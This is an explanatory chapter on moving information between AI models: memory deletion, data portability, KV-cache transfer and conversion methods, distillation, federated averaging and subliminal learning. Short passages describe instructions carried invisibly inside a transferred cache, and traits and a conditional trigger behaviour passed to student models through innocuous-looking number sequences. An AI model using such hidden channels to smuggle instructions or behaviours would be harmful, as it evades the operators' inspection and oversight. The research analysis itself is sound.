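To delete a record properly, the store must track which other records were derived from it. Ameur and colleagues treat everything in the model's context as a possible source of what the model writes. Their system, Linera, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of all its sources. When the user deletes a message, Linera makes that message's key impossible to compute, and every summary based on the message becomes unreadable, even in old backups. In their largest test, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and none after deletion with Linera.

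The method also destroys a lot of harmless text. If a memory draws on f turns and the user deletes a random share p of all turns, the chance of losing that memory is

1 − (1 − p)ᶠ

If 1% of turns are deleted, a note based on 4 turns has a 4% chance of being lost, and a summary based on 100 turns has a 63% chance. Ameur and colleagues measured loss rates of 3.8% for notes from four-turn windows and 73% for summaries of whole sessions, which drew on more than 100 turns. The operator can have the model rewrite lost summaries from the remaining turns. Using short notes avoids most of that work, and it also led to better answers in Ameur and colleagues' tests.

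Deleting a record from a shared store doesn't delete copies already saved elsewhere. If B copied the alarm code into its own saved memory, the museum has to delete it there too. The shared store should keep a small marker with the deleted record's ID, so that a late synchronisation doesn't bring the record back. A new upload to Gemini could presumably also restore a deleted chat if the old service's export still includes it.

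### The right to take data elsewhere

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to data portability. A person can obtain the personal data she has provided to a company in a structured, machine-readable format and give it to another company, or ask the first company to send it directly if this is technically feasible. The right applies when the company relies on her consent or on a contract with her to process the data. Only individuals have this right, so the museum can't use it to move its catalogue.

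The main guidance is *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016) by the Article 29 Working Party, which advised on EU data protection. Under these guidelines, the data a user has "provided" includes data generated by her activity, such as a list of songs she played. The company receiving the data doesn't have to accept it, and must not keep parts it doesn't need. The original company doesn't have to delete its copy just because the user has moved the data.

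Direct transfers are still rare. In *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), DTI, which works with technology companies on data transfers, calls them a work in progress with few exceptions and doubts that technical difficulty is a plausible excuse. The Anthropic and Google imports still rely on the user to copy text or upload a file.

The right doesn't cover what a company has inferred about a user. Suppose A has saved three things about the museum's user: she prefers short replies, she usually works in the evening, and deadlines make her anxious. She told A the first, and the second comes from logs of her activity, but A inferred the third, so its operator doesn't have to include it. DTI's *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) supports this limit, partly because companies use inferred data to improve their services.

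Saved memory is hard to divide into what a user said and what the system concluded. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined users' ChatGPT memories and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. About 52% contained psychological insights about the user, yet 84% were directly grounded in what users had said. A memory that restates a user's words is probably portable. One that mixes those words with a conclusion is much harder to classify, and the portability guidance predates these products.

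She can often get more than Article 20 guarantees. Anthropic includes all memory in its data exports, and she can use the GDPR's right of access to request personal data that Article 20 doesn't cover. If she pastes A's inference into B, she has arguably provided it to B herself, so it would be portable from B.

The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. It requires "continuous and real-time" portability, so a user could keep two services synchronised instead of moving once. The Act covered no AI assistants when Bendinelli reviewed it in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* (2025). Draft EU guidelines exclude inferred data from this requirement too, according to Baker Botts' *EDPB and European Commission Issue Joint Guidelines*. In May 2026, the European Commission expected to publish the final guidelines by the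 end of the year (Agence Europe, *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR*, 2026).

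## Passing a model's internal state

Messages, shared stores and imported memories all deliver text, which B's model has to process, in a step called prefill, before it can use it. A's model has usually processed the same text already, and the KV cache it computed may still be on A's servers. In principle, B could load that cache and skip its own prefill.

Two copies of one model can pass internal state between them without conversion. The copies have the same weights, so an operator can move a cache to another machine and the copy there can continue from it. Operators deliberately keep different customers' caches apart because of the leaks described earlier, so two tenants can't share a cache without permission. If the tenants use different models, the cache also has to be converted to the other model's format.

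### Why another model can't read the cache

Suppose A runs Qwen3-14B and B runs Qwen3-32B, two models whose weights Alibaba has published. Each layer of a model has its own tables in the KV cache. The 14B model has 40 layers and the 32B model has 64, so if B loaded A's cache, 24 of B's layers would have no tables to load.

Each layer also divides its keys and values among several KV heads, which work in parallel. Models can differ in how many KV heads they have and how many numbers each head stores per token.

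The rows may not match either. Models from different companies usually have different tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens. If A's tokenizer treats "catalogue" as one token and B's cuts it in two, every later row in A's tables is one place off for B. Many models also rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and the angles can differ between models.

Even if all of this matches and the software can load the cache, the receiving model may not be able to use the contents, because each model learned its own way of representing text. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whose caches have exactly the same shape. When the 8B model answered from the 4B model's cache, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 91% to 39%. In the other direction, the 4B model fell only from 87% to 83%. Two smaller Qwen3 models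 that also share a shape dropped to about 24%, roughly what guessing among four options would give.

### How large the cache is

For a model in which every layer stores every token, the size of the cache is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value, and the head dimension is how many numbers each head stores for one of them. Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CacheLink*, give 8 KV heads with a dimension of 128 for both of the models in this example. With the usual two bytes per number, A's model needs

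2 × 40 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 163,840 bytes

or 160 KiB for each token. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a GiB is 1,024 × 1,024 KiB.) A history of 8,192 tokens therefore takes up 1.25 GiB. The same history as English text is about 32 KiB, so the cache is roughly 40,000 times as large.

| Model | Layers | Cache per token | Cache for 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 112 KiB | 0.88 GiB |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 36 | 144 KiB | 1.13 GiB |
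| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 160 KiB | 1.25 GiB |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 256 KiB | 2 GiB |

A small model can still have a large cache. Qwen3-0.6B has about a fiftieth as many weights as Qwen3-32B, but its cache is almost half as large.

Storing each number in one byte would halve these figures, at some risk to quality. Some newer designs also store less. In Gemma 3, a Google model, five of every six layers use only the last 1,024 tokens. In Qwen3.5, three of every four layers replace the growing tables with a fixed-size memory. The formula overstates the cache size of such models, and a translator has to handle each kind of layer separately.

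### Merging two caches

Cache-to-Cache, the method that Fu and colleagues developed, combines the caches of two models that have read the same question. It works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver each read the question and build their own cache.
2. Software matches their tokens by turning each of the receiver's tokens back into text and cutting that text with the sender's tokenizer. If one token becomes several, it uses the one that covers the most characters.
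3. It matches their layers from the end, pairing the last layer with the last, then the one before with the one before, until the shallower model runs out.
4. For each matched pair of layers, a small neural network called a fuser takes in both caches and computes a correction to the receiver's cache.
5. The receiver writes its answer from the corrected cache.

For layer n, the correction is:

C′ₙ(X) = Cₙ(X) + Fₙ(Cₙ(X), Sₘ(X))

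X is the question, Cₙ is the receiver's own cache at that layer, Sₘ is the sender's cache at the matching layer, and Fₙ is the fuser. The receiver's cache stays in the sum, so the fuser only has to learn what to add. Each layer also has a gate, which training can close where the fuser's output does more harm than good.

Fu and colleagues left both language models unchanged and trained only the fusers, on 500,000 examples, to make the receiver predict the right answer. For one pair, the fusers had 478 million weights, compared with the receiver's 596 million. Training took 45 to 54 hours of processor time per pair, although accuracy was close to its final level after nine hours.

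The main tests used Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, with three senders and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average accuracy over the four sets. In the text condition, the sender wrote a note and the receiver read it along with the question.

| Sender | Sender alone | Receiver alone | With a text note | With Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.6% | 37.0% | 42.6% | 48.0% |
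| Llama3.2-1B | 32.4% | 37.0% | 42.4% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2.6% | 37.0% | 45.8% | 48.8% |

The last sender did so badly alone because it often ignored the instructions, and its cache was still useful.

Cache-to-Cache was also faster. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, a question from one of the sets took 445 milliseconds, compared with 1,596 using a text note. Writing the 80-token note took 1,312 of the 1,596 milliseconds, while fusing the caches took 90.

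The text note was a weak baseline, though, because the prompt told the sender to describe the necessary background in one sentence and not to solve the question. The cache had no similar limit and could carry a leaning towards one of the answers.

Most of the improvement seems due to the fusers and the extra training that came with them, rather than to the second model. When Fu and colleagues used a copy of the receiver as the sender, average accuracy still rose from 37.0% to 46.4%. Replacing that copy with Qwen2.5-0.5B added only 1.5 points.

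More importantly for the museum, both models had read the question. The experiment therefore tested whether a second model's processing helps with an input the receiver already has, not whether a cache can deliver a document the receiver has never seen. When the researchers replaced the receiver's own cache with a converted version of the sender's, average accuracy fell to 21%, worse than guessing. Cache-to-Cache in this form couldn't give B the project's history, because B has never read it.

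Cache-to-Cache may work better combined with text than alone. On a set of school mathematics problems, the receiving model solved 41% by itself. An explanation written by another model raised this to 61%, Cache-to-Cache raised it to 63%, and using both together raised it to 78%.

### Replacing the reading step

*CacheBridge* (Qu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tries to hand over the whole history. The receiving model gets a converted cache and reads only the new question before answering. The main case is a small model that begins a task and passes it to a larger one, as when Qwen3-14B hands over to Qwen3-32B.

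The conversion is linear, which means that it only multiplies and adds. For each layer of the receiver, the software chooses the eight sender layers whose caches best predict it. It then takes the keys that one head stored for a token in those eight layers and joins them into a row x of 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers. The receiver's key is approximately

k = xW + b

where W is a table of 1,024 × 128 weights and b is a row of 128 numbers. Values have a W and b of their own. Every token uses the same tables, so they don't grow with the history. For this pair there are 64 layers, 8 heads and 2 kinds of table, which makes 1,024 tables and about 134 million weights, or 512 MiB at four bytes each.

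To find W and b, Qu and colleagues ran both models on the same 500 passages of web text and compared the caches. They then fitted the weights with ridge regression, which keeps the squared error small while penalizing large weights. The software removes the sender's position angles from the keys before converting them and applies the receiver's angles afterwards.

A further step adjusts the values. The receiver uses the cache only through its attention mechanism, which takes a weighted mix of the values, so a small error in a heavily weighted value matters more than a large error in one that gets almost no weight. Qu and colleagues therefore corrected the value tables to bring the mix closer to what the receiver's own cache would have produced. Over ten tasks and five pairs of models, this raised the average score from 72% to almost 100% of what the receiver achieved by rereading.

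#### Speed

Avoiding prefill saves time only if moving and converting the cache is faster. Qu and colleagues measured three earlier methods on the Qwen3 pair, and all were slower than rereading the text at every length tested. At about 8,000 tokens, a linear map took 2.8 times as long as rereading, the same approach with a neural network took 3.2 times as long, and Mixture-of-Translators took 11 times as long.

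With the linear map, each of the receiver's four GPUs (the processors that run the model) received about 24 GiB, although the calculation needed less than 2 GiB of it. CacheBridge converts the cache on the sender's GPUs and sends only the result, 0.5 GiB to each receiving GPU. It also converts the cache in blocks of 2,048 tokens, so it can convert one block while sending the previous one.

The table shows the time until the receiver's first token, with both models on one server.

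| History | Rereading the text | CacheBridge |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 78 ms | 113 ms |
| 1,000 tokens | 88 ms | 118 ms |
| 2,000 tokens | 123 ms | 119 ms |
| 4,000 tokens | 205 ms | 128 ms |
| 8,000 tokens | 399 ms | 159 ms |

At 32,000 tokens, CacheBridge was about six times as fast. Below 2,000 it doesn't pay, so the system sends short histories as text.

The figure was larger in a simulated customer-service workload, where the average wait fell by 98% at five requests per second. Most of that reduction came from shorter queues, because the rereading system couldn't keep up with the requests. At one request per second, the wait fell by 30%, from 0.33 to 0.23 seconds. In a separate run of the 165 tasks, the larger model succeeded on 43 with the converted cache and 44 with rereading.

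#### Quality

Averaged over five pairs of models, CacheBridge kept 97.9% of the rereading score on chat and reasoning tasks and 102.9% on tasks about a supplied document. The average above 100% probably reflects the tests more than the quality of the conversion. In one sample of general-knowledge questions, the earlier linear map scored 80%, while the receiver with its own cache scored 56%. A conversion is unlikely to add that much knowledge, so the receiver may have been losing marks for something else, such as how it chose or formatted its answer. On questions that combined facts from several long passages, the same map cut the score from 58% to 35%.

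Some results were also well below the average. In multi-turn conversations, CacheBridge kept only 31% of the score when Qwen3-8B handed over to Qwen3-14B. A larger set of tables raised this to 89%.

Qiu and colleagues got much worse results from CacheBridge when they built their own version of it. They also reported the sender's score when it answers alone. If the larger model does worse with a converted cache than the smaller model does by itself, there is no reason to switch to it. The table shows averages over seven tests.

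| Handover | Sender alone | Receiver after rereading | CacheBridge, rebuilt | CacheLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 38.7% | 48.1% | 32.3% | 50.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 40.0% | 45.2% | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3 8B to 14B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 19.3% | 44.6% |
| Yi-1.5 9B to 34B | 34.3% | 43.0% | 16.7% | 37.1% |

By this measure, the rebuilt CacheBridge failed for all four pairs. Qiu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and appear to have used an earlier description of CacheBridge, so the result isn't conclusive. But it suggests that CacheBridge is hard to reproduce.

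CacheLink begins with a linear map and adds a correction. It trains the correction on the receiver's answers, whereas CacheBridge fits its tables to the receiver's internal numbers. The correction changes the squared error between the converted cache and the receiver's own by less than 0.4%, yet it improves the scores. In a related test with the linear map alone, the error fell as the history grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, while the score dropped from 19% to 2%. An operator checking a conversion therefore has to test how the receiver performs with the converted cache, not just measure the error.

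CacheLink's averages rely heavily on short questions. On BABILong, a test with facts hidden in 32,000 tokens of text, it scored below the sender in three of the four pairs. This is a serious weakness because a transfer would save the most time on long histories.

CacheBridge works only within one family of models that share a tokenizer. Qu and colleagues ran it on one server, and then on two servers joined by a data-centre network with a nominal speed of 1.6 terabits per second. They didn't test it over the internet or between two companies.

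### Different families, no training and model updates

Other methods relax one of CacheBridge's requirements, usually by adding another.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) translate caches between model families in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*. Their method, Mixture-of-Translators, was the slowest in the timing test. It trains several translators for each pair of models, and a gate picks which to use for each token. Between small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, it reached an average accuracy of 57.6%, which is 95% of what the receivers achieved with their own caches. It is slow because the receiver still has to process the context again to rebuild the rest of its cache. The method mainly saves storage, because a group of agents can keep one cache and translate it when another model needs it.

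*A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for one model to use another's cache instead of processing the text itself. When Qwen2.5-7B received the cache from Llama 3.1-70B, it scored 44.0%, compared with 45.7% when it processed the text itself, and the delay fell from 899 to 138 milliseconds. The 138 milliseconds don't include the 70B model's processing time, so the transfer only makes sense if that model had to process the text anyway.

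Their evidence is also thin. In a test within the Qwen2.5 family, using a 7B model's cache raised a 1.5B model's accuracy from 27.6% to 34.5%, which is eight more correct answers out of 116. The delay measurements used three samples for each range of lengths.

Khare avoids training altogether. His method, CacheFuse, works only when the two caches have the same shape, and it mixes them with a single number θ between 0 and 1:

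fused cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache

With an equal mix of the Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B caches, the 4B model answered 86.6% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 78.0% for the 4B model alone and 85.0% for the 8B model alone. The headline scores use the θ that did best on each test, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance. When the 4B model was the sender, a text hint beat CacheFuse on all four tests. As in Cache-to-Cache, both models have to read the same prompt, so CacheFuse can't pass on a document that only the sender has seen.

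Passing internal state is easier when an operator updates its model, because the old and new versions have the same structure and closely related weights. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, loaded the old version's cache into the new version without converting it. They hid values in a long list and asked the new model to find one of them. The table shows how often it succeeded with a list of about 32,000 tokens.

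| Update | With its own cache | With the old version's cache |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 25.5% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55.2% | 13.0% |

The averages in the third row understate how many answers changed. The new DeepSeek model got 13 of the 49 questions wrong that it had answered correctly with its own cache, and correctly answered 24 that it had previously got wrong.

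On ordinary questions about long documents, the same DeepSeek update produced its first token two to five times as fast. The score stayed about the same on one set of questions but fell by 3 points on another and 7 on a third. With shorter documents of around 1,700 tokens, loading the old cache was slower than rereading the document.

A system can also pass activations, the numbers that flow from one layer to the next and from which each layer computes its keys and values. In Qwen3-14B, one layer's activations are 5,120 numbers per token, which take up 10 KiB, a sixteenth as much as the full cache. But they contain less of what the receiver needs than the full cache does. Lee and colleagues tested Interlat, which converts the sender's last-layer activations into input the receiver can use. It averaged 39.1%, compared with 57.6% for their own method, and they suggest that the missing layers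 may be part of the reason.

| Method | Can the receiver skip reading the history? | Which models? | What must somebody prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | No | Different families | Trained fusers for each pair |
| CacheBridge | Yes | One family | Fitted tables for each pair |
| CacheLink | Yes | Tested within families | Fitted tables and a trained correction |
| Mixture-of-Translators | No | Different families | Trained translators for each pair |
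| Li and colleagues' layer | Yes | Different families | A trained converter for each pair |
| CacheFuse | No | Caches of identical shape | One mixing number |
| Direct reuse | Yes | Versions of one model | Nothing, apart from testing |

### When sending beats rereading

B can always get the text and read it. Sending the cache is faster only if the transfer and conversion together take less time than B's prefill. The text itself is so small that its travel time hardly counts. If S is the size of the cache in bits, L the speed of the link in bits per second, c the time for conversion and loading, and T the time for rereading, the condition is:

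S / L + c < T

The link must therefore be faster than S / (T − c). If c is zero, the minimum speed is the cache size divided by the prefill time.

For 8,192 tokens, A's cache is 1.25 GiB, or 10.7 gigabits, and B needs about 0.4 seconds to reread the text. If A sends its own cache and B converts it, the link must carry at least 27 gigabits per second for the transfer to take no longer than rereading. CacheBridge converts the cache before sending it, so the link carries the 32B model's 2 GiB cache instead, and the minimum rises to 43 gigabits per second.

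Conversion raises the minimum network speed. CacheBridge took 0.16 seconds when both models were on one server and the link added very little time. If all of that time counts as c, 0.24 seconds remain for the network transfer, and the minimum is about 70 gigabits per second. The real minimum is probably somewhat lower, since CacheBridge converts and sends at the same time.

The following times cover only the transfer, at the full nominal speed of each link.

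| Link | Text, 32 KiB | Qwen3-14B cache, 1.25 GiB | Qwen3-32B cache, 2 GiB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 0.3 ms | 10.7 s | 17.2 s |
| 10 gigabits per second | 0.03 ms | 1.1 s | 1.7 s |
| 100 gigabits per second | 0.003 ms | 0.11 s | 0.17 s |
| 1.6 terabits per second | under 0.001 ms | 0.007 s | 0.011 s |

Over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second, B could receive and reread the text in less than half a second, but the cache would still be arriving after 17 seconds.

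The minimum transfer speed is lower when the receiver is slow to reread the history. Qiu and colleagues report that CacheLink took 0.97 seconds for a history of 32,000 tokens and was 7.27 times as fast as rereading, which therefore took about 7 seconds. The 32B model's cache for that history is 8 GiB, so sending it in the same time requires only about 10 gigabits per second, not counting conversion time. Transfers are therefore most worthwhile for long histories and overloaded receivers.

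The museum's summary, by contrast, is around 500 tokens, or 2,000 characters of English, but its cache in A's model would be 78 MiB. At that length, CacheBridge took longer than rereading the text even inside one server, so no network could make the transfer worthwhile.

### What two companies would have to agree

A and B could exchange the catalogue project as text today, because each accepts text from its users. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's public API lets a customer download a KV cache or load one from elsewhere. A2A can carry files, so a message could include a cache, but B's server would have no way to load it.

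B's operator would have to change its serving software, which may not be much work if the operator controls the servers. Qu and colleagues modified about 50 lines of the scheduler in SGLang, a program for running language models. Qiu and colleagues couldn't load their caches through the standard interface of vLLM, another such program, and ran their tests on different software.

Agreeing on what to reveal would be harder. Fitting a converter requires the caches that both models produce for the same text. For the Qwen3 pair, CacheBridge used 128,000 token positions, or about 20 GiB of cache from the sender and 31 GiB from the receiver. Anyone can produce these caches because Qwen's weights are public. If a company that keeps its weights secret shared such caches with a competitor, it would reveal a large sample of its model's internal state, along with the number of layers and heads.

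The agreement would also need maintenance, because the converter might need to be replaced whenever either model is updated. Each direction needs its own converter, so ten models that all exchange caches would need 90. Fu and colleagues tried a shared intermediate format that would reduce this to 20 parts, one for sending and one for receiving per model, but they tested it with only two senders and two receivers.

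The customer would have to give permission for A to share a cache that she can't inspect. Before A's summary goes to B, she can read it and delete a donor's name. Deleting the name's rows from a cache would leave traces of it in the later rows, which the model computed after reading the name. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, a model read worked examples before a question, and the researchers then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model still answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never read the examples. To remove the name properly, A would have to delete it from the text and recompute the cache.

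It seems doubtful that exchanging caches would improve privacy, although Fu and colleagues suggest it could because no readable text passes between the models. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, a model could find exact values in a cache it hadn't produced, so an operator that receives a usable cache can ask its own model what the cache contains.

A cache can also carry instructions. Tao and colleagues gave an untuned version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash the cache that the finished model had computed from a prompt. With its own cache, the untuned version usually repeated the question and scored 0%, but with the finished model's cache it followed the instruction and scored 91% on lists of about 2,000 tokens. An instruction hidden in A's documents could presumably reach B in the same way, and B's operator couldn't search the cache for suspicious sentences as it can with text.

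An organisation that controls both models needs none of these agreements. If the museum ran Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on its own servers, it could fit the converter itself, and the donors' names would stay on those servers.

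## Passing information through training

A cache or a message reaches B while B is working on a task. Information can also reach B through its training data, but this is much slower because B's operator must first train a new version.

### From a web page to a later model

Suppose A writes a page about the catalogue and the museum publishes it. The page includes the sentence "The ink on the 1920s cards is too faint to scan." Several things have to happen before B can learn this from the web:

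1. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, finds the page. It may miss a new page that no other site links to, and the museum's site may block it.
2. The page survives filtering. Operators typically remove duplicates, spam and text that looks low in quality, and a long list of catalogue cards could easily look like spam.
3. B's operator includes the page in a training run. One sentence among trillions of tokens may change the weights too little for the model to recall it later.
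4. The operator releases the new model, which it may delay or cancel after testing.
5. Somebody asks B a question that brings the fact out.

If the page had a 50% chance of being collected, a 50% chance of passing the filter and a 10% chance of leaving a usable trace, the fact would reach the new model once in 40 attempts on average. These numbers are invented, but the real probabilities would multiply in the same way.

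The museum can't choose B as the recipient, because any company that collects the page can train on it. It also can't choose when that training happens, and the 14 March deadline would almost certainly pass first. If the museum later corrects the page, a model that has already learned the old version keeps it.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and the recipient's operator decides which outputs to collect. B's operator could send A thousands of questions about cataloguing and train B on the answers. The operator needs only the text that A gives any customer.

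If A's operator cooperates, B can also learn from A's probabilities. Suppose A has written "The ink is too" and gives the next word as "faint" with a probability of 0.7, "pale" with 0.2 and "light" with 0.1. The finished text would show only the word that A picked. Training on the probabilities reduces

loss = −Σᵥ p_A(v) ln p_B(v)

where v runs over the possible next tokens, and p_A and p_B are the two models' probabilities. If B starts with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.89. It falls to its minimum of 0.80 when B matches A exactly.

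In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained several models this way, using only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. If each token number and its probability together take six bytes, each position takes 192 bytes, about 48 times as much as the text.

The recipient may also have to disclose more. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had the student write the text while the teacher supplied probabilities for each token. If the models belonged to different companies, A's operator would receive a large sample of text written by B's unfinished model. The two models' vocabularies also have to overlap, because the loss compares probabilities for the same tokens.

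Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when competitors distil those models. All the major providers now forbid using their outputs to train competing models, according to *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) reports these figures as allegations, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter.

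Anthropic also claims that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, the recipient chose both the source and the timing of a transfer that the sender was trying to prevent.

### Federated averaging

Two museums might want a shared cataloguing model without showing each other their cards. Federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google for data on phones, makes this possible. A server sends every participant the same model. Each participant trains it on its own data and returns the new weights, and the server averages them:

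w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is participant k's version of a weight, nₖ is its number of training examples, and n is the total. Suppose that a weight starts at 0.50. Museum 1 has 3,000 cards and its training moves the weight to 0.58, while museum 2 has 1,000 cards and ends at 0.42. The average is

0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.54

The server does the same for every other weight, sends out the result and starts another round.

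The cards stay where they are, but the weights can reveal something about them. McMahan and colleagues point out that one update to a very simple model, which only records which words occur, can show exactly which words a person typed. The risk is greater with only two participants. If museum 1 knows both card counts, it can use its own weight to work out museum 2's from the average: (0.54 − 0.75 × 0.58) / 0.25 = 0.42.

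The participants must also start from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, the result was far worse than either network. When the two networks started from the same weights and trained on different examples, the average was better than both. Different companies built Models A and B separately, so their operators can't simply average them and would have to train a new common model.

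The table compares what the parties disclose and how much data they exchange. The distillation figures assume 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the last row assumes a model with 14 billion weights at two bytes each.

| Method | What the sender discloses | What the recipient discloses | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a page | The text, to everybody | Nothing | About 2 KB for a short page |
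| Distillation from text | Its answers | Its questions | 40 MB of answers |
| Distillation from probabilities | Its answers and the 32 likeliest tokens at each position | Its questions, or its own model's writing | About 1.9 GB |
| Federated averaging | Its new weights and number of examples | The same, since everyone sends and receives | 28 GB each way, per participant and round |

### Subliminal learning

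A distilled model can also acquire traits that its training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely followed in their own experiments:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, such as "378, 232, 489".
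3. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and keeps 10,000 examples.
4. The researchers train a student on these examples. The student is a copy of the same base model and never receives the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different questions.

The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B.

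Training on any numbers might change a model's answers, so Tang and colleagues also trained a control group of students on numbers from the unmodified model, with the same settings, and counted only the difference between the two groups.

#### How large the effect is

The size depends heavily on how the student learns. Most of these studies used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank is the number of independent directions in which that addition can change each table of weights.

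Nief and colleagues found the strongest effects at middle LoRA ranks and none when they trained all the weights, and concluded that LoRA caused the effect. They also found the effect fragile. In one setting, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%, but only 12.9% of the time when they removed the model's usual system prompt before asking.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the pattern across ranks came from using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. With a suitable rate for each and 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. LoRA therefore makes the effect easier to produce but isn't necessary. Repeating a small set of examples was a poor substitute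 for adding new ones.

#### How numbers can carry a preference

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training the student to predict those numbers shifts its activations in nearly the same direction. When the student is the same model as the teacher, this shift also makes it favour cats. When Blank and colleagues reversed the student's shift along that direction, over half of the acquired behaviour disappeared.

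Part of the signal can be in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. The random sequences produced 40–92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models and 5–36% in four OLMo models.

#### Whether the models must share a base

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference transferred only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Tang and colleagues tested this by changing the models' starting weights, training data and design separately. The table shows the share of students whose preference for the target animal was stronger than any control student's. It also shows the median rise among those students only, which is larger than the typical student's gain.

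| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

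All these results were well above chance, so a shared base isn't strictly necessary, but it still makes a great difference when the students learn from numbers. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. Some of the strongest cross-model results in Pythia also came after long training that made the students worse at ordinary language.

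When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teacher-student pairs with the same base model. But the teacher can assign probability to the animal's name even when the name doesn't appear in the text. In a test with two sizes of Pythia, removing animal names from the calculation stopped almost all transfer from the smaller model to the larger.

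#### Why this is not a way to send messages

The experiments show that training can make a student more likely to behave like its teacher, in a way that the researchers already know to look for. They don't show that B would learn the museum's deadline if A hid it in a list of numbers.

A preference also contains little information. Identifying one of 16 animals takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, while an arbitrary eight-digit number takes about 27. A sender could in principle combine many traits into a longer message, but none of these studies tried to send and decode such a message.

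Dubiński and colleagues came closest to testing arbitrary content. They trained a teacher to imitate a randomly generated function that turns four numbers into four others, then trained a student on the teacher's unrelated writing. They scored both with R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that a model's predictions explain. The teacher scored 0.92. The student scored 0.38 when it learned from the teacher's probabilities, compared with 0.27 for a simple linear formula fitted to the correct answers. A student that learned from the text alone scored 0.00, although it learned to answer with four numbers.

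A conditional behavior transferred more successfully. The teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a female name and 0% of the time when it contained a male name. The link between names and French is arbitrary, so the channel isn't limited to simple preferences. But a message that is right about a quarter of the time is of little use for communicating a deadline, and producing a weaker version of this effect from text alone took 4.5 million sequences.

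### Agreement without communication

Models from different companies can agree because they trained on the same text, just as copies of one model do. If a museum's web page gives the wrong year for a compass, every model that trained on the page may repeat the mistake. Shared errors are therefore weak evidence that one model copied another.

The models may also derive from the same model, such as an open model that two companies adapted separately. Feng and colleagues found that many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word. The students were all copies of a Qwen model whose default instructions include that name, which probably explains the answer.

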